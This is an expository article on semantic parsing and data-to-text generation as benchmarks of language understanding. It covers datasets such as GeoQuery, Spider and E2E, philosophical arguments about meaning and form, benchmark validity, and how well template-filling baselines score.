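# Semantic parsing and data-to-text generation as tests of language understanding, and their weaknesses

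## The two tasks and their benchmarks

Semantic parsing maps a sentence of ordinary language to a formal representation of its meaning, such as a query that a database can run. A good semantic parser lets people with no programming skills put questions to a database. Data-to-text generation does the reverse, turning structured data, such as a table or a set of facts, into text that states its content. *Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025) lists these established uses of data-to-text generation: financial reports, product descriptions and news items about sports matches, earthquakes and elections.

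Researchers have also used the two tasks to test whether a language system grasps meaning. The tasks can expose misunderstandings that a conversation might hide, because each example pairs a text with a formal meaning representation that specifies the intended content. A parser that misreads a question should produce a query that retrieves the wrong result, and a generator that misreads a table should write something false.

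The idea of judging a program's understanding by how it responds to a request is older than any of the datasets in use today. In the early 1970s William Woods and colleagues built LUNAR, which translated geologists' typed questions about the Apollo moon rocks into formal queries and ran them over a database of chemical analyses. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, from about the same time, held typed conversations about a simulated table-top of coloured blocks and carried out commands to move them. Success was the natural standard for both. If the query retrieved the right samples, or the simulated arm picked up the right block, the program had, in some sense, understood the request. Semantic parsing inherited this standard, and data-to-text generation later adopted the reverse, judging whether a program's text correctly describes the data it was given.

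### From a question to a query

GeoQuery, a set of questions about the geography of the United States, contains the question of which states border Texas. A person needs no notation to understand it, but a database does. Zettlemoyer and Collins (2012), in *Learning to Map Sentences to Logical Form*, a paper first presented in 2005, write its meaning as follows:

`λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, texas)`

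This is a logical form, written in the lambda calculus. The part `state(x)` is true if x is a state, and `borders(x, texas)` is true if x borders Texas. The symbol ∧ means "and". The opening `λx` makes the whole expression a function of x, which in effect picks out everything that meets both conditions: New Mexico, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana. The first condition excludes Mexico, which also borders Texas.

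GeoQuery's creators used a different notation, based on the logic programming language Prolog. A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, gives the core of the query, and with its standard wrapper the whole reads:

`answer(A, (state(A), next_to(A,B), const(B, stateid(texas))))`

Here the commas between conditions mean "and", A and B are variables, and `const` fixes B as Texas. The wrapper `answer` marks A as what the questioner wants to know.

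The same question also has a version in SQL, the standard language for databases that keep their content in tables. One table in the SQL version of GeoQuery, `border_info`, has two columns. Its first rows, as *Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) reproduces them, look like this:

| state_name | border |
|---|---|
| alabama | tennessee |
| alabama | georgia |
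| alabama | florida |

Rajkumar, Li and Bahdanau (2022), in *Evaluating the Text-to-SQL Capabilities of Large Language Models*, print the dataset's query for the corresponding question about Missouri. With Texas in Missouri's place, and without the nicknames that the dataset gives to its tables, it becomes:

`SELECT border FROM border_info WHERE state_name = 'texas'`

This query selects the rows of the table `border_info` whose first column is Texas and returns the values in their second column. It omits the condition that the answer must be a state, because the table lists only states. The database's structure therefore partly determines how much of a sentence's meaning a query has to include.

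The question about Texas is about as easy as GeoQuery gets. Zettlemoyer and Collins also give the logical form for "What states border the state that borders the most states":

`λx. state(x) ∧ borders(x, argmax(λy. state(y), λy. count(λz. state(z) ∧ borders(y, z))))`

The expression is best read from the inside out. For any state y, `count` gives the number of states z that y borders. `argmax` then selects the state with the highest count, and the outermost part collects the states that border it. (The question's wording doesn't allow for ties, although Missouri and Tennessee both have eight neighbours.) The vocabulary is hardly larger than in the first example, but the structure is more complex, and a parser that attached "the most" to the wrong phrase would get a different answer.

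Zettlemoyer and Collins's system assembled such formulas from the words of the sentence, using a lexicon that pairs each word with a grammatical category and a piece of meaning. In "Utah borders Idaho", the two names contribute `utah` and `idaho`, and the verb contributes a function with two open places, `λx.λy. borders(y, x)`. The verb first combines with the name on its right, which fills one place and leaves `λy. borders(y, idaho)`, a description true of anything that borders Idaho. This then combines with the name on the left to give `borders(utah, idaho)`. The system learned most of the lexicon from sentences paired with their logical forms. It generated many candidate entries, including absurd ones in which "borders" is a name for Idaho, and pruned those that were not useful.

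Later systems mostly dropped the explicit grammar. Instead, a neural network reads the question and writes the query symbol by symbol, and the parts of the query need not correspond to parts of the question. Both kinds of system can produce the same query, so a correct query alone does not show which method produced it.

### From data to a description

The E2E dataset, whose name stands for "end-to-end", consists of restaurant entries with descriptions in English. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2018), in *Findings of the E2E NLG Challenge*, give this entry as an example:

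`name[The Wrestlers], priceRange[cheap], customerRating[low]`

The description that goes with it reads: "The wrestlers offers competitive prices, but isn't highly rated by customers."

The text includes all three facts but very little of the original wording. The value "cheap" has become "competitive prices", and "low" has become a negation. The word "but" adds a natural-sounding contrast that is not in the data. "The Wrestlers is a cheap place with poor ratings" would have been equally correct. Generation differs from parsing as a test mainly because an entry like this has an open-ended number of good descriptions, whereas a question usually has one correct answer in a given database.

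A description can also leave out a fact that is in the input, which is called an omission. The writer would have made one by not mentioning the ratings. Another fault is a lack of faithfulness, which is the degree to which a text states only what the input supports. The text would have lacked faithfulness if the writer had added that the restaurant stands by the river. A fluent sentence can have either fault or both, and a reader who doesn't have the data can't tell.

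Programmers traditionally broke the task into stages. In the classical sequence that van Miltenburg and Lin describe, a system first decides what information to communicate, then how to order it, which words to use, how to refer to each person or thing, and how to divide the facts among sentences. It then produces the text. End-to-end systems instead learn to go from data to text in a single step. The E2E benchmark does not require the first decision, since the system is supposed to express everything in the entry. Other benchmarks do require it, which makes them harder.

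### Kinds of meaning representation

Semantic parsing also uses notations other than logical forms and database queries. *A Survey on Semantic Parsing* (2018) distinguishes logic-based notations, graphs, and programming languages such as SQL. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) combine nine parsing datasets in 22 languages in *XSemPLR*, which covers eight meaning representations, all but one of which a computer can execute. They point out that these representations are not equally expressive. For instance, GeoQuery has a fourth notation, in which the question about Texas is written `answer(state(next_to_2(stateid(texas))))`. This notation has no variables; each function applies to the result of the one inside it. It is easier to produce, but it cannot express everything that the lambda calculus can.

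Researchers often chose these notations for practical reasons. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Geoquery* page, Rohit Kate and colleagues developed the version without variables because their learning algorithm could not handle variables. According to the same page, the original Prolog notation was meant only as a direct way of getting from sentences to database queries, not as a suitable representation of natural language in general. The output of a semantic parser captures as much of a sentence's meaning as the database needs, even when people call it "the meaning" of the sentence.

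Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) is more ambitious, since its designers wanted to cover sentences on any subject. An AMR is a graph, with points for things and events and labelled links for the relations between them. The graph for "The boy wants to go" has a point for the wanting, one for the going and one for the boy. Two links lead to the boy, because he is both the one who wants and the one who would go. The sentence mentions him only once, so a parser has to recover the second role. AMR leaves out tense, so "The boy wanted to go" receives the same graph. There is no database on which to run an AMR, so researchers have to score parsers by comparing graphs.

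Generation datasets often use simpler notations. The E2E entry above is an attribute-value list, which gives the properties of a single restaurant and their values. A triple in the Resource Description Framework (RDF), a standard for publishing data on the web, states a fact as subject, predicate and object, for example "Texas, capital, Austin". Triples can link up when the object of one is the subject of another. From "Texas, capital, Austin" and "Austin, river, Colorado", a writer can make one sentence about a state capital on the Colorado River, or two sentences, with Austin called "the city" in the second. An attribute-value list offers few such choices.

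### Datasets for semantic parsing

A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed way of scoring, so that different groups can compare their systems. The oldest one still in regular use for parsing is ATIS, the Air Travel Information System, which came out of American research on spoken language around 1990. It pairs users' requests to a flight-booking system with queries that annotators wrote by hand. *Learning a Neural Semantic Parser from User Feedback* (2017) reports 5,418 requests. The requests average eleven words, and their SQL queries average 67 words and symbols. Much of that length comes from having to join the separate tables in which the database stores cities, airports and flights.

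GeoQuery, by John Zelle and Raymond Mooney in Austin, followed in 1996. Its 880 questions are about Geobase, a small database of geographical facts that the software company Borland published in 1988. Ana-Maria Popescu and colleagues added a table-based version in 2003, with SQL for 700 of the questions. Bill MacCartney notes in a tutorial on semantic parsing that GeoQuery was a standard evaluation for many years and that its questions can nest phrases to any depth. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) compares nine datasets for text-to-SQL, which is semantic parsing with SQL as the output, and in its figures GeoQuery has the most deeply nested queries.

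These datasets are tiny by the standards of neural networks, and annotating more questions by hand is expensive. WikiSQL, which Victor Zhong and colleagues released in 2017, avoided this expense by starting with the queries instead of the questions. A program generated queries about individual Wikipedia tables, along with stilted questions to match, and crowd workers (people paid to do small tasks online) rephrased the questions in fluent English. The resulting dataset has 80,654 questions about some 26,500 tables, but its queries are simple. Each query uses only one table, and Finegan-Dollak and colleagues found that more than half of the dataset follows a single pattern, which looks up one column where another has a given value. ATIS has about a fifteenth as many questions but 50% more patterns.

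Spider, which Tao Yu and colleagues published in 2018, was meant to be both large and difficult. College students wrote its questions and queries for 200 databases, which cover 138 subject areas and have about five tables each. *Generating Logical Forms from Graph Representations of Text and Entities* (2019) gives the totals as 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries. Deng, Chen and Zhang stress in *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) that Spider, unlike the older datasets, tests systems on databases that were not used in training. A system for GeoQuery can learn once that rivers have a length, but a system for Spider has to work out where the relevant information is from the names of unfamiliar tables and columns.

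BIRD, released by Jinyang Li and colleagues in 2023, uses databases closer to those that companies have. It has 12,751 questions over 95 databases, some of which are large and contain messy data. Many questions come with a written hint about the subject, such as what counts as a normal blood test result, because language skill alone would not let a system infer this from the column names.

### Datasets for generation

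For data-to-text generation, the method of collection matters even more, because it determines how closely the texts agree with the data. In 2009, Percy Liang, Michael Jordan and Dan Klein introduced WeatherGov, which pairs nearly 30,000 sets of weather data (temperature, wind, cloud cover and so on) with existing local forecasts from the US National Weather Service's website. In 2017, Sam Wiseman, Stuart Shieber and Alexander Rush introduced RotoWire, which also uses existing texts and matches close to 5,000 summaries of professional basketball games with the games' statistics. Each game has hundreds of numbers, but a summary reports only a few, so a system must decide which are worth reporting. The journalists who wrote the summaries also knew things about injuries and earlier games that the statistics do not contain.

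For WebNLG and E2E, both from 2017, people instead wrote texts to fit the data. Claire Gardent and colleagues built WebNLG from DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia. Each input is a set of up to seven RDF triples, which crowd workers expressed in English.

For E2E, Jekaterina Novikova, Ondřej Dušek and Verena Rieser collected 51,426 descriptions of 6,039 different entries, about eight for a typical entry. The entries draw on eight attributes, such as the type of food, the area and whether the place suits families. For a fifth of the data, workers saw a picture with icons on a city map instead of a list of attributes and values. An earlier trial had shown that people given a list tended to reuse its wording, and that texts written from pictures were more natural and more informative, though the pictures also introduced some errors. The instructions told workers to mention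 everything in the entry, but they didn't lose pay for skipping an attribute, so some of the human descriptions in the dataset are incomplete.

ToTTo, which Ankur Parikh and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University released in 2020, combines the two approaches. The researchers took sentences that appeared next to a table on Wikipedia pages. Annotators highlighted the cells that supported a sentence and then edited the sentence, deleting whatever the table did not support. A system receives the table with the highlighted cells and has to produce the edited sentence. There are over 120,000 training examples, and because the cells are already highlighted, the system avoids most of the decisions about which data to include, which make RotoWire so hard.

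### Training, testing and prompting

Nearly all of these benchmarks are split into separate parts. A system learns from the training data, which pair inputs with correct outputs. Researchers often use the development data to compare versions of a system as they work on it, and they save the test data for the final evaluation. If a system were tested on the examples it learned from, it could score perfectly by memorizing them, and the score would not measure how well it handles new inputs.

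E2E has 4,862 training entries, 547 development entries and 630 test entries, and no test entry matches a training entry even when restaurant names are removed. GeoQuery's usual split is less strict. It only ensures that no pair of question and query appears in both the training and test data, so a system may train on a question about which states border Texas and be tested on the same question about Massachusetts.

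Three scores are very common. Exact match compares the form of the system's query with that of the gold query, which the annotators marked as correct. Execution accuracy compares the results the two queries return on a given database. BLEU compares the word sequences in a generated text with those in one or more human-written reference texts from the dataset.

The first two can easily disagree. For example, if a table of borders lists each border from both sides, a query can find the neighbours of Texas by looking for Texas in the second column and returning the first. This query returns the right states but does not match the gold query.

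Until about 2020, researchers normally trained a system on a benchmark's training data before testing it. Today's language models are first pretrained on enormous amounts of general text, and can then be either fine-tuned or prompted. Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on the benchmark's examples. In prompting, the user writes an instruction, possibly with a few examples, and the model responds without further training. A fine-tuned model has typically been trained on thousands of examples that reflect the dataset's questions and its annotators' habits, while a prompted model has only the information in the prompt and whatever it may have picked up in pretraining.

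Rajkumar and colleagues compared prompting with fine-tuning in 2022, using models that are now several generations old. They prompted Codex, an OpenAI model trained on text and computer code, with questions from Spider's development data. When the prompt contained only the question, the model had no way of knowing what the tables were called, and its execution accuracy was 8.3 percent. Accuracy rose to 67 percent when the prompt also described the tables and included three sample rows from each. The best fine-tuned model in the comparison reached 79.1 percent.

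On GeoQuery, however, Codex did much better with up to forty examples in its prompt than a model fine-tuned on the same examples. Some of what Codex learned from the examples was just the annotators' conventions. When asked for the state with the smallest population, it at first sorted the states by population and took the top one. After ten examples, it found the minimum population and then the state that had it, as GeoQuery's annotators do.

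A year later, Zhang and colleagues found that Codex performed much worse. With eight examples in the prompt, it averaged 18.5 percent across their multilingual datasets, while mT5, a model fine-tuned on the full training data, averaged 58.2 percent. This doesn't really contradict the earlier study, because mT5 had far more examples to learn from, and for most of the datasets Zhang and colleagues counted only exact matches, which puts a model at a disadvantage if it has had little chance to learn a dataset's conventions.

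Prompting has since become a common way to do both tasks, and some of the older benchmarks are no longer difficult. Van Miltenburg and Lin consider the English part of WebNLG more or less solved, and report that researchers have shifted their attention to languages with much less available text.

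## Arguments about whether the tasks measure understanding

A system that does well on GeoQuery or WebNLG is useful whether or not it understands anything. Treating its score as evidence of understanding takes an argument, and a reasonable version has three premises:

1. Knowing what a sentence means involves knowing the conditions under which it would be true.
2. A formal meaning representation fixes those conditions exactly.
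3. If a system reliably maps new sentences to correct representations, or new representations to correct sentences, the best explanation is that it is sensitive to those conditions.

If all three hold, reliable performance on new input is evidence that a system understands meaning, but not proof, because the system might succeed in some other way.

### Truth conditions and compositionality

The first premise comes from truth-conditional semantics, a long-standing approach to meaning in linguistics and philosophy. Someone who understands "Texas borders Kansas" may not know whether it is true, but knows what the map would have to look like for it to be true. Questions are neither true nor false, so understanding "What states border Texas?" means knowing, for any given map, which answers would be correct.

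Semanticists describe a possible state of the world with a mathematical structure that lists things and the relations between them, and a database is much the same kind of structure. If someone edited GeoQuery's table of borders so that Texas bordered Kansas, the same query for the neighbours of Texas would now return Kansas as well. The query therefore specifies the conditions an answer must meet, not just the answer itself. A system that had only stored the names of the four real neighbours would answer correctly for the real map but would omit Kansas after the edit.

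The third premise relies on compositionality, the principle that the parts of an expression and the way they combine determine its meaning. Because phrases can contain other phrases, a few words can form an unlimited number of questions, such as which states border Texas, which states border states that border Texas, and so on. Nobody could memorize them all. People can understand them because they know the words and the ways of combining them, and a program that does as well presumably has something that serves the same function. This inference works only if the test contains new combinations, and many neural parsers have failed on those.

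Truth conditions also define the two faults in generated text more strictly. A text is faithful if it is true in every situation that fits the input data. It has no omissions if the data are correct in every situation in which the text is true. "The Wrestlers is a cheap riverside restaurant with low ratings" fails the first condition, because the restaurant could fit the E2E entry without being near a river. "The Wrestlers is cheap" fails the second, because it could be true even if other details in the entry were wrong.

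Some of what people call meaning falls outside this framework. Replacing "but" with "and" in the human description of The Wrestlers would remove the contrast without changing the truth conditions. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes linguistic meaning, which is what a sentence means in any context, from speaker meaning, which is what a speaker wants to communicate with it on some occasion. A person who asks which states border Texas may want to know whether a road trip can avoid Oklahoma. The gold query does not represent that goal, so the two tasks test at most a part of understanding.

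### Translation from one string to another

A common objection is that a logical form is just another string of symbols. `borders(x, texas)` looks meaningful to an English speaker because it contains English words. If someone replaced the symbols throughout the dataset and the database, so that the formula became `p7(x, c12)`, the queries would work exactly as before. On this view, a parser only turns strings into other strings, which it could do without understanding either. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which a man who knows no Chinese follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters and gives answers that convince people outside that he speaks the language.

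The objection does expose a gap in the second premise. A formula has truth conditions only under an interpretation of its symbols. In practice, the database software supplies this interpretation when it runs the query, after the parser has finished. Even the database contains only the word "texas" and other words stored next to it.

Still, "only translation" understates the achievement. A rulebook that always produced correct Finnish would have to account for every difference in meaning that affects the Finnish sentence. A parser likewise has to treat "the largest state that borders Texas" differently from "the states that border the largest state", though the words are nearly the same. The third premise is about this sensitivity to differences in meaning. Whether the sensitivity amounts to understanding, or is only something that understanding requires, depends on what meaning is.

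### Bender and Koller on form and meaning

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against learning meaning from text alone in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), published in 2020. They define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that speakers use them to convey. These intents concern a world outside language. A language model learns by predicting missing or following words in text, so its training data contain only form. Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn meaning, however much text it is trained on.

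They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and one day cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. It may even get by when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, because B often replied to such messages with a compliment. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

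When Bender and Koller gave A's plea for help with the bear to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, its replies were useless. Current models give sensible advice about bears, so they pass this particular test. That doesn't refute the argument, since these models were trained on a great deal of text about bears and the octopus had only overheard two people. But it suggests that the octopus may have failed because it lacked information about bears, not because its information came as text.

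Bender and Koller restrict their claim to training on form, which is important for semantic parsing. They accept that a reading comprehension dataset, which pairs passages with questions and answers, contains information beyond form because it specifies how pieces of text relate in meaning. A model trained on it might therefore learn some aspects of meaning. They also accept that a learner could acquire meaning from text combined with data about the world, insofar as those data represent what speakers intend.

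By the same reasoning, their argument does not rule out that a parser learns something about meaning from GeoQuery's pairs of questions and queries, or that a generator does so from WebNLG's pairs of facts and texts. The argument applies more directly to a pretrained model that receives only a question and a description of the tables. Even that case is unclear, because web text includes computer code with its results, tables with captions, and other material that partly connects language to something other than language.

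### What assertions can teach

Bender and Koller also considered whether a system that had seen any amount of computer code, but never a program's output, could learn to run programs. They raised a possible counterexample to their own argument. Programmers write tests such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`, in which the assertion stops the program if x does not equal 3. Programmers normally write assertions that they expect to hold, so code contains hints about its own meaning.

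Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, study mathematically whether meaning can be learned from form alone. They assume that every valid expression e in a language has a value, or denotation, written ⟦e | κ⟧, which may depend on the surrounding text κ. The learner can consult a perfect "assertion oracle", which answers whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The oracle is deliberately more reliable than real text, so if it is not enough to learn from, ordinary text shouldn't be either.

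The learner succeeds if it can "emulate" the language. A program μ examines each expression, asks the oracle a finite number of questions and writes down a representation. A second program δ, which has no access to the oracle, compares two representations and decides whether the expressions have the same value in a given context. For all expressions e and e′ that are valid in κ, the two programs must satisfy:

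`⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is true`

The same pair of programs has to work for every language in a class, because the learner does not know in advance which language it faces.

The first theorem shows that μ can emulate languages with "strong transparency", in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Simple arithmetic is an example, since `2+6` is always 8. μ goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle on whether each one equals the expression. It stops at the first match and records that string's position in the order. For both `2+6` and `5+3` the first match is `8`, so μ gives them the same number. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself.

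The second theorem shows that this can fail when values depend on context. Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages from short Python programs like this one:

`def leq(): return n < M`
`print(leq())`

Each program has its own number in place of n, while M is a hidden number that is fixed for the whole language and may be infinite. If M is infinite, `leq()` is always true. Suppose the learner checks this for several values of n up to 1,000, and the oracle confirms it each time. A language in which M is 1,001 would have given the same answers, so the learner writes the same representations for both languages. But when n is 2,000, `leq()` is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so the learner must be wrong about one of the languages. However many questions the learner asks, the same problem arises at larger values of n.

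The impossibility result of Merrill and colleagues holds, but for a demanding definition of understanding. It allows no errors, so it would exclude a person who understands a language and sometimes slips. They write that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect those to be harder. They also note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find M by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, that takes about twenty questions. If M had no upper limit, a human with the same finite set of answers couldn't identify it either, and we don't normally conclude that humans can't learn what "less than" means.

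The variable-free notation is the GeoQuery notation closest to strong transparency. In a fixed database, `next_to_2(stateid(texas))` refers to the same places wherever it appears, but in English, "it" or "the state" can refer to something different in every sentence. The theorems show that what a parser can learn depends on the language and on the information in the training data. Because references in English change in this way, the theorems don't settle whether a parser can learn the mapping between English and the notation.

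### Functional and inferential accounts of meaning

Christopher Potts has been one of the main defenders of the possibility that language models understand. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) distinguish three views of understanding in a chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. Internalists hold that understanding consists in retrieving the right internal representations in response to language. Referentialists hold that it is being in a position to know what would make sentences true. Pragmatists hold that it is a disposition to use language in the right way, including drawing the right inferences, regardless of the internal process.

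Potts and colleagues argue that the octopus lacked crucial information. If the cable had also carried images, sound and sensor readings from the islands, the octopus could have learned to associate them with words. It might still have had too little data, but that would be a practical difficulty, not a limit in principle. They know of no definitive reason why a model trained to find patterns in such data could never understand language, but they don't think it's obvious that one could.

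The three views differ on what a benchmark can show. A pragmatist can accept a behavioural test as a direct measure of understanding if the observed behaviour indicates a reliable disposition. On the other two views, such tests are imperfect because an unsophisticated system may pass through gaps in the test, and a system with the right internal mapping may fail to show it. Potts and colleagues therefore recommend examining and manipulating a model's internal representations as well. They also observe that when systems have exceeded estimates of human performance on a benchmark, researchers have usually decided that the test was flawed. This may mean that researchers always had more than behaviour in mind.

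Inferential accounts hold that an expression's meaning lies in its relations to other expressions. Part of knowing what "car" means, for example, is knowing that anyone who buys a car buys a vehicle. If these accounts are right, the objection that parsing merely relates strings to strings is much weaker, because relations between expressions are what a speaker has to master. A parser captures one such relation when it maps "What states border Texas?" and "Which states are next to Texas?" to the same query.

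Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that language models have meaning in this inferential sense and, in a weak form, in the referential sense. Models are too small to memorize most of their training text, so they have to guess when predicting it, and he thinks that guessing well requires a model of how things in the world are related. As evidence for reference, he points out that language models arrange words in much the same way as separately trained systems arrange images or words of other languages. The arrangements are similar enough that researchers can match them up with little or no labelled data. Søgaard calls this reference weak because it connects words to other representations of the world rather than to the world itself.

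His case against pure memorization is strong, but it doesn't show that models understand. As he acknowledges, models can learn spurious correlations, and a system that relies on these is guessing even if it hasn't memorized the answers. This is the most important possibility to consider when interpreting a benchmark score.

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey in which researchers were about evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some nontrivial sense. Of the 480 people surveyed, 51 percent agreed that it could.

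### From a task to a capability

People who disagree about what understanding is can still ask whether a score is good evidence for a more specific ability. Schlangen (2020), in *Targeting the Benchmark*, reconstructs the reasoning that papers on new benchmarks usually leave implicit. The reasoning is that an agent needs certain capabilities to be good at a task, and that competent speakers have and use these capabilities, so a model that does the task well represents progress towards modelling competent language use.

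A high score may not show understanding, for two reasons. First, the dataset may not represent the task well. Schlangen's example is a dataset of questions about images in which a statement is true if and only if it mentions giraffes. A model could get every answer right without looking at an image, even though every answer in the dataset is correct. Second, the task may not require the capability it is meant to test. People may be able to do a task only by understanding the sentences, because they would never notice the statistical patterns that a machine exploits, so the task could be a fair test of understanding for people but a poor one for machines.

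Schlangen also points out that it matters how precisely one names the capability a task requires. The claim that parsing questions requires the ability to parse questions is true by definition, so it is uninformative. A more specific claim, such as that parsing GeoQuery requires working out which phrase "the most" belongs to, could be wrong, and researchers can check it. Saying that a task requires "understanding", without further detail, is closer to the first kind of claim.

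An intelligence test examines someone who already functions in the world, but the benchmarks Schlangen had in mind also supplied the training data. Their scores therefore mainly measured how well an algorithm could learn the capability from a particular dataset. A model that is prompted instead of trained on the benchmark is closer to a person taking a test, although nobody may know what was in its earlier training data.

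Psychologists can't directly observe traits like intelligence either, and they have long discussed such problems under the name of construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark's construct validity as the degree to which its score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks. Only 53 percent of the benchmark papers presented any evidence of validity, and 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and the reviewers give writing a correct SQL query for a question as an example of such a task. A good text-to-SQL score is therefore direct evidence of a useful skill, whether or not it is also evidence of understanding.

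*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) expresses the general problem as `M(F) ∧ A → I`, meaning that measurements M of a set of models F support an inference I only together with additional assumptions A. The most modest inference is that a model will do about as well on more examples of the same kind. It holds if the test data are independent of the model, are a random sample of the relevant examples, and are numerous enough. GeoQuery's usual test set has 280 questions, so even when the other two conditions hold, a score of 90 percent has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

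Concluding from a benchmark score that a system understands questions about geography requires assuming that the result would carry over to other datasets and that the task represents the ability well. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends using a theory of how related capabilities are connected to make testable predictions. For example, a system that understands questions about borders should also recognize paraphrases of them and notice when a statement about borders contradicts a table. If it parses the questions perfectly but fails at all such related tasks, the benchmark probably measured something other than understanding.

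### Other explanations of high and low scores

For parsing and generation, four rival explanations of a high score are especially plausible.

| Explanation | How it could produce a high score | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The system has already seen the test question with its query, or the data with their description. | It does equally well on examples that nobody had published when its training ended. |
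| Templates | The system picks a familiar query or sentence and fills in the names. | It handles patterns that are absent from the training data. |
| Dataset regularities | One word predicts the right query in this dataset, so the system can ignore the rest of the question. | It still succeeds after someone changes the questions so that the word no longer predicts the query. |
| Lenient scoring | A wrong query happens to return the right result, or a false sentence shares most of its words with a reference text. | Its outputs also pass stricter checks, such as running the query on several different databases. |

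More than one of these explanations can apply to the same system, so ruling one out does not show that the system understands. A parser might fill in templates for most questions and get its remaining points from lenient scoring. Using templates does not by itself prove a lack of understanding, since experienced weather forecasters also reuse sentences. It matters more whether the system can do anything else when no template fits.

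Low scores need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, the use of that capacity on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and gives an example from false-belief tests, in which a model must predict what a character who lacks some information will think. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the correct continuation than to an incorrect one.

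Formal output makes this problem worse. A system may understand a question about Texas and still make a mistake in the SQL. It may also follow a different convention from the annotators, as Codex at first did on GeoQuery. Bean and colleagues found that 21 percent of benchmarks required structured output formats, which can be difficult for models to produce. They recommend testing the formatting skill separately and allowing retries. For text-to-SQL, one could give a model an unambiguous description of each query in plain English and see whether it can write the SQL. If it can't, its errors on the original questions are weak evidence of how well it understood them.

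Sometimes the input doesn't contain the information a correct answer requires. Codex's very low score on Spider without a description of the tables is an extreme example. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a comparable case from sociology, the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers tried to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the models did badly, and some researchers wondered whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. To conclude that, one must first rule out that the sample was too small or that the data left out important factors.

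## How well template-filling systems score

Researchers can check whether a benchmark requires understanding by testing a system that clearly has none. For these two tasks, the obvious choice is a system that can only fill in templates, which are fixed queries or sentences with slots for names and values. If it has a stored query for the neighbours of a state, it can handle "What states border Texas?" by putting "texas" in the slot, but it can't write a kind of query it hasn't stored. If such a system gets 80 percent of a test right, scoring 80 percent on that test doesn't require the ability to build new kinds of query.

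That is a conclusion about the test. Another system with the same score might also be filling templates, or might be doing something far more sophisticated. We need other evidence to tell which.

### Choosing a query and filling its slots

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues built a template-filling system for text-to-SQL in 2018. They first marked the names and values that each question shares with its query. In "What states border Texas?" the only one is "Texas", and putting a variable in its place leaves this template:

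`SELECT border FROM border_info WHERE state_name = state0`

A program collects all such templates from the training data, so nobody has to write any by hand. When a new question arrives, a small neural network processes it in both directions and predicts which slot, if any, each word fills and which stored template fits the whole question. The program then puts the labelled words into that template. The two predictions don't have to agree, so the network may predict a template with two slots after finding only one name.

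This turns parsing into a sorting problem, and it can work only if the test questions need queries that also occur in the training data. On the usual question splits, those queries very often do occur there. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues counted the distinct queries in each dataset after replacing names with variables. GeoQuery has 246 for 877 questions. Advising, which they built from questions students might ask about university courses, has only 211 for 4,570 questions. Much of the repetition in Advising arose because they collected paraphrases of each original question and then swapped in other courses, departments and teachers, so one question about who teaches a course next semester became many.

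They also counted patterns more coarsely, ignoring table and column names as well. By this count, a query for the rivers that cross Florida has the same pattern as a query for the cities in Alabama, since both look up one column where another has a given value. GeoQuery has 98 of these patterns, and the most common covers 327 of its questions. In WikiSQL, the pattern shared by the Florida and Alabama queries covers 42,816 questions, more than half of the dataset.

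This template system would still fail on WikiSQL, because the tables and columns vary so much that nearly every question has its own query, even with the names removed. WikiSQL's repetitiveness helps a different kind of shortcut, in which a system always writes the most common query pattern and only has to predict two columns and a value.

The following table gives the template system's accuracy, in percent, on the question splits of five datasets. Restaurants contains questions about places to eat, and Scholar about academic publications. The "best neural system" is the best of five that generate the query symbol by symbol. The last column gives the score the template system would have had if it had chosen the right template whenever the training data contained one and had filled every slot correctly.

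| Dataset | Questions per distinct query | Template system | Best neural system | Best possible template score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | 21.7 | 80 | 70 | 100 |
| ATIS | 5.6 | 46 | 51 | 69 |
| GeoQuery | 3.6 | 57 | 71 | 78 |
| Restaurants | 16.4 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Scholar | 4.2 | 52 | 59 | 84 |

The template system beat all the neural systems on Advising, but it was 14 points behind on GeoQuery and five to seven points behind on the other three datasets. Some of the differences came from recognizing names. When the researchers first replaced the names in the questions with variables, the template system scored 89 percent on Advising, and three of the four neural systems in that comparison scored 88. On ATIS, the template system scored 56 percent and the best neural system scored 58. The neural lead on GeoQuery did not shrink.

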